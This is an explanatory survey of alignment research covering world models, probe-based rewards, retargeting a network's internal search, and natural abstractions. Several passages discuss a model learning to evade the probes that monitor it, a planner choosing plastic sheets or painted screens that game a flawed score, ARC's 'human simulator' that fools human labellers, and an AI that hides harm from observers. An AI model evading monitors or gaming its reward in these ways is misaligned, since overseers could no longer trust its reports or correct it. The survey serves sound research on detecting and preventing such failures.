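V-JEPA 2 has the world model and the planner from this design, but it uses a photograph in place of the hardwired cost. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, counts the robot's ability to plan without a task-specific reward as a success. This makes V-JEPA 2 a good demonstration of a learned model, but it doesn't test whether anyone can write the hardwired cost.

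*VJEPA* (2026) points out that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, makes a single prediction with no measure of its uncertainty, and proposes a version that predicts probabilities. Probabilities matter when a goal is about something hidden. If the elms are equally likely to live or die, a single predicted encoding can't represent both outcomes, so the planner can't weigh them against each other.

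### Rewarding what a readout reports

The programmers could use many pictures instead of one, and look for what the pictures of trees have in common. They could do this with a readout, often called a probe, which is a small function that predicts labels from a model's internal activity. Researchers run labelled examples through a trained model and train only the readout, leaving the model unchanged. For the park, a linear readout would be a list of 4,096 weights.

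Readouts work well on many ordinary concepts. Assran and colleagues trained one on their video encoder, which had learned without labels, and it identified the object in 85.1% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. (Their readout was a four-layer network, so it may have done a fair amount of the work itself.)

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used readouts as the reward in reinforcement learning. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, to hallucinate less, meaning to make fewer false claims. Checking every claim with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, but a model's internal activity often carries information about whether a claim is likely to be true. Their method works like this:

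1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labels each claim as supported or not.
2. One readout learns to find the claims in Gemma's text, and another learns to estimate how likely each claim is to be false.
3. When the second readout flags a claim, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more readouts, trained on Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

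A readout for good corrections doesn't necessarily measure whether the text is readable. The researchers therefore multiplied its score by two scores from the original Gemma, for legibility and for staying on topic.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. The original model hallucinated about 31% less when the readouts flagged its claims and its own corrections were inserted. So much of the total reduction came from using the readouts as monitors, and using them as rewards had a smaller effect.

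The readouts also missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of the 56% they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. But computing the rewards with readouts for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

### Does training against a readout spoil it?

Many researchers worry that a model trained against a readout will learn to evade it. For example, Gemma could keep inventing dates but come to represent them internally the same way as dates it knows, so the readout would no longer detect the invented ones.

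Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward readouts on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. Training could not change the frozen copy, so the new model could influence its reward only through what it wrote.

They then checked whether the readouts still worked on the trained model itself. They used the readouts to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, based on either the original model's activity or the trained model's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become evasive. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

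This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run of 360 steps, and the researchers say more optimisation could plausibly change the result. A model could also still find text that fools the frozen copy.

Freezing has another drawback for a system that keeps learning. If the park's world model later develops a much better concept of disease, the system will still evaluate plans using the old concept in the frozen copy. Updating the copy would fix this, but the readout might then need new labels.

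### Retargeting the search

A system trained with a readout as its reward might learn to pursue something else that happened to correlate with the reward. Alignment researchers call this the inner alignment problem. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes avoiding it by setting the system's goal directly, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search".

The strategy assumes that the system has an internal concept of what its designers want and a general-purpose search process that can plan for many different targets. The designers would find both and make the concept the search's target. If the park's AI already had a process that could plan for cheap electricity or tidy paths, they would make that process plan for trees.

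Wentworth thinks designers would probably have to build the target out of several of the AI's concepts, because no single concept would match it. They might also have to repeat the procedure during training to keep a half-formed search process from pursuing something bad. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". He wouldn't want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

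*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the concepts people care about could exist in the AI but be very fuzzy, because training makes a concept only as precise as the training objective requires. The park's plastic trees are an example.

### Networks that plan in Sokoban and mazes

Experiments can partly answer whether trained networks contain a search process. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, and its designers didn't give it an explicit world model or planner.

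The researchers trained linear readouts to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

They then changed the plans. Each readout has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each answer $k$, such as "left" or "never". To write that answer into the network's plan for square $(x, y)$, they added the weights to its activity there:

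$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the network takes the short route. They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

| What they redirected | Success with trained readouts | Success with random weights |
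|---|---|---|
| The player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

(The ranges cover the network's three layers.) This is good evidence that the routes are part of how the network chooses its moves. But the network kept its original goal, since it still had to put every box on a target to count as a success.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans, and the process looks a lot like a search. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another route form.

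The network's search may be retargetable only in a narrow sense. If the search starts from wherever the network represents a target, then writing a false target into the network's activity could well make it push a box to that location. But it isn't obvious where to write a goal like "keep the boxes off the targets", because the rule that boxes belong on targets may be spread across the connections that extend the plans.

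*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. By editing the activity that tracked the cheese, the researchers could send the mouse to some other parts of the maze, though not reliably to all of them. This supports the idea that designers can sometimes find a target inside a network and move it, but a location in a maze is much simpler than human welfare.

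### Would a search work for a new goal?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader doubted that powerful AI would work by running a search that anyone could retarget. A system that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It has to generate a short list first, and most of its intelligence may be used in generating that list. If an AI comes up with ten plans for generating electricity, making it pick the best one for trees might not help the trees much.

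Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own shortcuts. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance to the exit, and try the most promising directions first. This shortcut works for any destination in the maze. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. A colleague's job, for example, had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

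Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Much of its strength comes from shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. If you wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be of little use, and you would have to recompute its tables of endgame positions. Similarly, an AI retargeted at human welfare might be much less competent than one that pursued the goal it was trained on. A third commenter thought this might not matter if designers retargeted all the relevant AIs, since the AIs would still serve human values well enough.

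The first commenter came to accept that a system could have the kind of search Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The Sokoban results are compatible with both views. The network can plan for boxes and targets in new arrangements, but nobody has shown that it can plan for a different kind of goal.

### Describing the goal in words

Hibbard suggested in 2011 that programmers could specify a goal in text, but he had no algorithm for matching the text to a learned model. Language models now do part of this matching. Because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, it can take the goal "keep as many living trees as possible, and don't count plastic ones" and grade a report on the park against it. The grade can serve as a reward or as a planner's score.

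This solves much of the programmers' problem. They don't have to define a tree or find a tree variable, and they can rule out a new kind of fake by adding a sentence. If the agent is a language model, they can put the goal in its instructions and may not need a separate judge.

A model's verbal judgements don't always reflect everything it represents, though. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10, then used the grades to choose the best of up to 256 attempts. Choosing from the same 256 attempts using readouts of Gemma's activity gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. The comparison somewhat favours the readouts, because they were trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma's verbal judgements were not. Still, Gemma's activity clearly contained useful information that was missing from its grades.

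For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a written goal leaves two gaps. One is between the agent's world model and the judge. A planner's predicted future is a list of numbers, so the translation $\tau$ is again needed to turn it into a report or a picture that the judge can assess. If the judge receives only what a camera would record, the written goal becomes a goal about camera images, however it is worded.

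The other gap is between the judge's understanding and the agent's motivation. The agent is trained on grades and might never see the sentence about trees, so it could learn to care about trees, or instead about getting favourable reports written about them. Starting from a language model reduces this risk, but Byrnes's worry about heavy training on reward applies here too.

### When a planner searches for mistakes

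Goal images, readouts and language-model judges all give a planner a way to score possible futures. Designers can test the scores on typical cases, but a planner searches for the highest score it can find, which may come from a case where the score is badly wrong.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a readout can look perfect and still fail. Let $T$ be the number of living trees and $G$ the amount of green in a predicted scene, measured so that one leafy tree adds one unit. Every training scene contains only leafy trees, so $T = G$. The readout happens to learn

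$$y = 0.5\,T + 0.5\,G$$

which gives exactly the right answer on all the training data. The planner has \$100. It can buy leafy trees for \$10 each, 15 bare saplings for the whole \$100, or green plastic sheets that cost \$1 and add one unit of green each.

| Plan | $T$ | $G$ | Readout $y$ | $y - 0.5\,\lvert T - G\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 10 leafy trees | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plant 15 bare saplings | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
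| Put up 100 plastic sheets | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The planner will put up the sheets, and the park will have no new trees. This plan is coherent and would be easy to carry out, so a system chasing errors won't necessarily behave erratically or get little done.

A better planner makes the problem worse, even with the same readout. Suppose one in every 10,000 plans the system might think of involves the sheets. A planner that compares 10 random plans has a 0.1% chance of coming across one of them, while a planner that compares 50,000 has a chance of over 99%.

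One defence is to penalise futures that differ from the training data. The last column of the table subtracts half the difference between $T$ and $G$, which was always zero in training. The planner now chooses the leafy trees. But it also rejects the bare saplings, which would have given the park the most trees, because the penalty applies to unfamiliar futures whether they are good or bad. Real designers would also have to measure unfamiliarity without labelled variables for $T$ and $G$.

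Another defence is to limit the search. Assran and colleagues restricted each movement of the robot arm to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unlike most of their models' training data. This protects against errors in the world model as well as in the score. If the model wrongly predicts that salt water makes trees grow, even a perfect tree counter will give a high score to a plan that uses it.

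The problem may not appear with moderate search. When Prasad and colleagues used their readouts to choose among attempts, the results kept improving as the number of attempts grew to 256. But the original model generated all of these attempts, so they were probably fairly ordinary text. A planner that could construct any text might find stranger examples.

The designers could also show people the plans that score highest, have them label the plastic sheets as a mistake, and retrain the readout. This works as long as people can recognise the mistakes.

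### What people would believe and what the model knows

People can't always tell when a concept applies. In its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People check on the diamond through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's world model might represent the theft, but the people watching would still see a diamond.

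ARC asks how to train a readout that reports what the world model represents. The obvious method is to have people watch footage and label whether the diamond is there. ARC describes two very different functions that could fit these labels. A "direct translator" finds the world model's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The same two functions could arise in the park:

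| Predicted future | Are the trees alive? | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary summer | Yes | Trees | Yes | Yes |
| After a fire | No | Stumps | No | No |
| Dead trees behind a painted screen | No | Trees | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, people label the trees correctly, so the labels can't distinguish the functions. In the third, people are fooled and label it "yes". Adding this case to the training data would favour the simulator over the translator. More labels could therefore make things worse if some are wrong in this way.

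Training may favour whichever function is easier to learn. Translation could be easy if the world model has a simple variable for living trees, but complicated if the model's concepts are very unlike ours, whereas a simulator could reuse whatever the model has already learned about people. ARC considered ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated readouts, and looked for cases where each would fail. It wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so its failure to find one doesn't show that most readouts are human simulators.

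If a planner maximises a human simulator's output, it will favour painted screens over trees whenever the screens are easier to produce. The AI in Wentworth's example hid the killings for the same reason.

The hallucination experiment has a similar problem, with Gemini in place of the people. Gemini produced the labels used to train the readouts, and it also measured the final results, with much the same prompts and tools. If the new model had learned to write falsehoods that Gemini accepts, both the reward and the final measurement would have counted them as true. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the judgements by hand to guard against such errors.

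They also argue that very simple readouts are less likely to learn an unintended rule than a large reward model is. Simplicity helps if the readout would have to build a human simulator from scratch, but it helps less if the model already represents whether most readers would believe a claim, because a simple readout could read that instead. A language model may well have such a representation, since it learns to predict what people write.

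Researchers can test for this with common misconceptions. If most people believe a false claim but the model has learned that it is false, a translator should report that it is false, and a simulator should report that it is true. The test requires someone who knows the right answer, so researchers can't run it directly on plans that nobody can check, which are the plans for which people would most need the readout.

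## Whether different learners form the same concepts

A readout for living trees is easier to train if the world model already has a simple variable for them. Wentworth's general method of translation also returns fewer errors if most human concepts have a match in the AI's model. Both depend on how much the concepts AIs form overlap with those people form. Wentworth expects a lot of overlap, and calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. If the hypothesis is right, a match will usually exist, but someone still has to find a way to point to it.

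### Three claims in one hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- The world has compact summaries. For most physical systems, a short description contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- A wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.
- The concepts people use in everyday thought and language are among them.

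His example of a summary is the angle of a gear. The gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but you need only the angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. The details of the jostling get lost in noise before they affect anything else. Similarly, if balls bounce around in a box for long enough, chaos makes it impossible to tell where they started, and only the number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box remain predictable.

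The first claim could be true without the others. Different learners might pick different summaries, or AIs might pick the same summaries as one another while humans use different ones.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the hypothesis more finely, into claims that include two that are easy to overlook. One is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or only the speed plus twice the temperature, or only the speed plus 2.1 times the temperature. If all of these were equally good, nothing would lead two learners to the same one. The other is that general learners can pick up a natural abstraction when they need it. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but will learn it from very few examples.

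People learn words easily, which is some evidence that different learners form the same concepts. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must have narrowed down the possible meanings before it heard the word. But babies, unlike AIs, have much the same brains as the adults who teach them.

### Two conditions on a latent variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical version. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions.

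- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, $P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of the gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. You can measure it precisely in either region, and once you know it, the positions of the molecules in one region don't help you predict those in the other.

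Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete description of $X_1$ satisfies mediation, because if you know everything about the first part, you can't learn more about it from the second. A constant satisfies redundancy. Mediation makes $\Lambda$ include everything the parts have in common, and redundancy stops it from including anything else.

Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how badly a variable fails each condition, in bits:

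$$\epsilon_{med} = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \epsilon_{red} = \max\left[H(\Lambda \mid X_1),\, H(\Lambda \mid X_2)\right]$$

Two errors measure how far a variable $\Lambda$ is from being a natural latent. The first is the information that the parts still share once we know $\Lambda$. The second is how uncertain we remain about $\Lambda$ after seeing only one part. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent, even if we allow fairly large errors.

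### Why one agent's latent must appear in the other's

Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the world, with latents $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. The theorem assumes that they divide the relevant part of the world into the same $X_1$ and $X_2$, make the same predictions about them, and each have a latent that satisfies mediation. Their models can otherwise differ in any way. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

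The proof in one direction is short. Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so once we know $\Lambda^B$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so both must be constant once we know $\Lambda^B$. Therefore $\Lambda^B$ determines $\Lambda^A$.

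With approximation errors, the same argument gives

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

where $\epsilon_{med}$ is the mediation error of Bob's latent and $\epsilon_{red}$ is the redundancy error of Alice's. The 2 is there because we use redundancy once for each part.

For the other direction, a complete description of $X_1$ satisfies mediation, so Bob could use either that or $X_2$ as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both possibilities, each part must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

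If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the function from $\Lambda^B$ to $\Lambda^A$ is the translation $\tau$ from earlier. The AI only needs latents that explain what the two parts have in common, which one would normally want from a good model. None of its variables has to look like the person's concept.

### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads, called its bias, is unknown and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. We flip the coin 1,000 times and call the first 500 flips $X_1$ and the last 500 $X_2$. For a bias near 0.5, each half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 500}$, or about 0.02.

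The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly, since the flips are independent once we know it. It fails redundancy, because we can't work out its tenth decimal place from 500 flips. We can fix this by rounding the bias, much as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* counts a die's bias as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". The table shows rough calculations for several candidates. For comparison, the two halves share about 3.4 bits of information in total.

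| Candidate latent | Bits it contains | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| The bias to the nearest 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The bias to the nearest 0.01 | 6.7 | 2.8 | nearly 0 |
| The number of heads in the first half | 9 | 5.6 | 0 |

The bias rounded to the nearest 0.1 approximately satisfies both conditions. Either half is usually enough to find the rounded value, unless the bias is close to a rounding boundary. The rounded value also accounts for most of the information the halves share.

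The number of heads in the first half fails redundancy. If the first half has 250 heads, someone who sees only the second half will typically be off by about 16 when guessing that number. A variable that records only whether the bias is above 0.5 fails mediation. Even if we already know that the bias is above 0.5, seeing 450 heads in the first half leads us to expect about 450 in the second, so the halves still share a lot of information.

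More flips would reduce the redundancy error in the second row, because fewer biases would be too close to a rounding boundary to round reliably. But they would increase the mediation error, because each half would reveal more about the digits that rounding leaves out. Both errors would almost vanish if the coin came from a box with only five types, with biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Either half would be enough to identify the type nearly every time, and the type would account for everything the halves shared. Natural latents therefore work best when the world comes in distinct types. Elms and oaks seem closer to the box of five types than to a coin that could have any bias.

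Wentworth and Lorell's calculation uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's exact bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so by the theorem, Bob's latent leaves at most $2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

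### When the predictions differ slightly

A person and an AI will never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem is not robust to the differences. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research programme, describes a cable that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output will match the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$.

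The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny for a million-bit message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet there is no way to translate Alice's into Bob's.

How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits is a small disagreement. It means that Alice and Bob each think the other's view is about a quadrillion times less likely than their own, though 50 bits is small next to a million. One commenter on the post compared them to scientists with rival theories of the brain, who may well change their concepts after one decisive experiment. Another doubted that people and language models, or two models with slightly different training data, would disagree in this way.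 A partial fix added to the post later limits how far apart two latents can be if both come from a particular construction, but the limit is loose and gets looser as the number of variables grows.

The assumption of similar predictions seems reasonable for ordinary trees. Alice and Bob's problem is more likely to arise when an AI has good reason to think people are badly wrong about how something works, as with ghosts.

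### What trained networks have in common

The theorem gives conditions under which translation is possible, but it doesn't show which concepts real systems learn. Most of the evidence on that comes from comparing neural networks.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, suggesting that neural networks are converging on a shared model of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the hypothesis as saying that networks learn surprisingly similar representations even when they differ in design, training data and objective, and that the similarity increases as they get better at their tasks. Huh and colleagues reported similar representations even between image and text networks.

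Researchers compare two networks by showing both the same inputs and checking which inputs each network represents similarly. They can't compare the networks number by number, because each can encode the same information differently. One method, mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the $k$ closest inputs to a given input in each network, measures how much the two lists overlap, and repeats this for every input. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarity scores for all pairs of inputs.

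These measures can disagree. Suppose two networks each place four pictures along a line:

| | Elm | Oak | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

In both networks, the elm and the oak are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry, so the overlap at $k = 1$ is perfect. But in network A the two trees are as far apart as the two vehicles, while in network B they are four times as far apart as the vehicles.

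Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the reported convergence comes from how researchers measured it. First, the similarity score of two unrelated networks depends on their width, the number of values they use to represent each input. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Deeper networks would therefore seem more alike even if they had nothing in common.

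To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues measured the score expected by chance by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's response to an elm might be paired with the other's response to a lorry. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA and two other global measures mostly stopped rising with network size after the correction, but mutual k-nearest neighbours and two related measures kept rising. Larger networks were more alike in which inputs they represented as neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

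Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed nearly full agreement between networks but supported the claim with the overlap between neighbours, one of the weakest kinds of agreement.

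Agreement about neighbours would still be useful to the programmers in the park, because a network that places elms near oaks and far from lorries has probably learned something like the concept of a tree. But two networks could both place plastic trees among the real ones, and get a perfect similarity score while making the same mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similarity between networks doesn't establish what their representations are about, and that networks may share spurious correlations. It suggests that strengthening the hypothesis may require looking at how systems use their representations in tasks.

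Most of these networks also learned from photographs that people chose to take or text that people wrote, so they are not very independent sources of evidence about the structure of the world. Some of what they share may come from us. That would be good news for anyone who wants AIs to have human concepts, but it would make the similarity weaker evidence that a very different kind of learner would form the same concepts.

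A more direct way to compare networks with people is to compare them with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if networks and brains are approaching the same representation, then whatever makes networks more like each other, such as greater size, should also make them more like brains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* goes further, saying that the evidence of convergence is already overwhelming for a range of systems, including the human brain. It adds that nobody agrees on what the representations are converging towards.

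A planner needs a model that predicts the effects of actions. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have studied convergence in images and language but have barely explored it in this kind of model. Besides comparing neighbours, the paper uses model stitching, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another and check whether the combination still works. Stitching is a stricter test than comparing neighbours because the second network must be able to use what the first one represents.

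Some older results count against strong convergence. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order. They also cite work from 2019 in which separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. As evidence for convergence, they mention that AlphaZero formed some of the concepts human chess players use. This is better evidence than most, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself rather than from human games.

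### Objections to the mathematics

Chan and colleagues wrote their critique two years before *Natural Latents* (2025), which answers parts of it. One complaint was that the theorems of the time dealt with infinite limits. The Telephone Theorem, an early result, describes which information survives as it passes along an endless chain of variables. But a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, even though noise would drown out that information long before it reached another galaxy. The theorem in *Natural Latents* avoids this problem because it applies to two parts at any distance and has explicit error terms.

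Their objection about the choice of variables still applies. Suppose two particles are either both near position $+10$ or both near $-10$, and each also varies a little by itself. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two positions, the side the particles are on is a natural latent, because it can be determined from either position. But a physicist might instead describe the particles by their average position and the distance between them. The side can be determined from the average but not from the distance, which is small in both cases. These two variables share no information, so the side is not a natural latent for them.

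The theorem avoids this by assuming that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. That assumption seems reasonable if the parts are two places or two times. It is more of a problem if the parts are things like "this tree" and "that tree", because the agents must then already share some concepts before the theorem can be used to show that they share others.

Another objection is that information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. For example, an AI could store the number of trees in the park in encrypted form. The number would still be a function of the AI's internal state, so it would count as translatable under the theorem, but nobody without the key could read it. Trained networks probably don't encrypt their concepts like this, but the evidence for that comes from experiments in which simple readouts recover many ordinary concepts, not from the theorem.

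Some of the hypothesis's central claims also lack mathematical proof. Chan and colleagues noted that no theorem showed that learners would adopt natural abstractions, or that the abstractions would be discrete or compact. Wentworth had once called the compactness claim basically proven, but later agreed that this was too strong. *Natural Latents* offers an informal reason to expect learners to adopt natural abstractions. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another will often end up using it. A reviewer of the critique thought that the programme also needed learning theory to determine which concepts a system could learn and how much data it would need.

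Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. In 2021 he planned to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, a program that would take in a simulated environment and report which concepts it contains. He could then point it at the real world and see whether it returned concepts that people recognise. Two years later, Chan and colleagues worried that no major experiments had taken place. They thought researchers studying the insides of networks directly might be making faster progress on the same question.

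### Friendship, honesty and chairs

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep using the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins. They rarely discuss anything like friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although many of the arguments about AI concern values of this kind. The post proposes a list of concepts on which to test the mathematics:

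- balls in general, and one particular ball called Bluey
- oranges
- an enclosed volume of gas
- dogs in general, and one particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The post describes a plan to construct latents for these concepts more rigorously than before. Even the physical examples need this work, because *Natural Latents* calculates its errors for the coin but states that its discussion of gases and dice contains no formalism. The case for shared concepts of physical objects rests on a theorem, some simple systems that fit it, and networks that group pictures in similar ways. There is so far little besides argument for shared evaluative concepts, which involve a judgement of good or bad.

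Different learners may not share concepts even for everyday objects. In the comments, one reader doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because what unites stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats is that one person can sit on them. An AI that never needed to sit, or to predict people who do, might have no use for the concept. Another reader mentioned studies in which people grouped objects mainly by shape, while dogs relied more on size and texture. If so, people and dogs may divide up the same objects differently even though they live in the same houses.

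Commenters discussed honesty the most. One described an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home as food. Most people wouldn't call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as something we communicate with. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might think of humans in the same way. Others compared an ambush in war, which is deceptive but arguably not dishonest, with a false surrender, which nearly everyone would condemn. One commenter replied that the word "dishonest" implies that the behaviour is bad, so people hesitate to use it for deception they approve of.

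This could limit the theorem's usefulness for such concepts. Alice and Bob might agree on every prediction about who will say what to whom and still disagree about which deceptions are bad, and their shared predictions would not settle the disagreement.

An AI that predicts people well might still learn what people call dishonest, and the two conditions suggest a way to check how well defined that concept is. Suppose two separate panels judge whether each of many acts was dishonest, and each panel says yes half the time. If the panels agree on 95% of the acts, knowing one panel's verdict leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the other's, out of a possible 1. If they agree on 60%, it leaves 0.97 bits, so the panels barely share a concept. Both agreement rates are hypothetical. Panels might agree often about lies between friends and much less about ambushes.

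Even if the panels agreed 95% of the time, that would only show that they share a concept of what to call dishonest. An AI that learned to reproduce their verdicts perfectly would be a human simulator, so it would call a liar honest if he fooled both panels.

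## Whether goals built on natural abstractions are privileged

Most learners would probably form much the same concept of a tree, but it is less clear that they would share a concept of honesty. If so, goals built on natural abstractions may be privileged, meaning that fixed code can install them much more reliably than most others. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A hardcoded goal has to select a concept that the system will learn.
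2. Fixed code can select a concept only if the concept forms reliably and has a cheap cue, as trees have green blobs.
3. Few concepts meet both conditions.
4. So few goals are easy to install.

### Testing the premises

The first premise doesn't cover every goal. Programmers can specify a reward that arrives through a sensor, or write a formula for information gain or empowerment, without selecting any learned concept. These goals are easy to install for reasons unrelated to natural abstractions. The premise holds for goals about trees, people and most other things outside the system, though these goals often need more than one concept. For example, a goal of having many living trees and no plastic ones needs concepts of trees, life and probably plastic.

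The second premise asks for two things that don't always go together:

| | Cheap cue | No known cheap cue |
|---|---|---|
| Most learners would form the concept | Trees, faces | Death |
| Few learners would form the concept | One company's crates, which carry a barcode | Trees planted on a Tuesday |

A natural abstraction such as death can therefore be hard to select. An unnatural concept can still be easy to select if its instances carry a barcode that a few lines of code can read. Designers can also add such cues to the world, for example by tying a barcode to every tree they plant on a Tuesday, though a planner with the goal of increasing the number of these trees might just move the barcodes.

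The system's other concepts also matter. Cannell's crude cat detector fitted "furry animal" better than "cat", and green blobs might fit "plant" better than "tree". If "plant" is also a natural abstraction, being natural doesn't favor "tree" over "plant".

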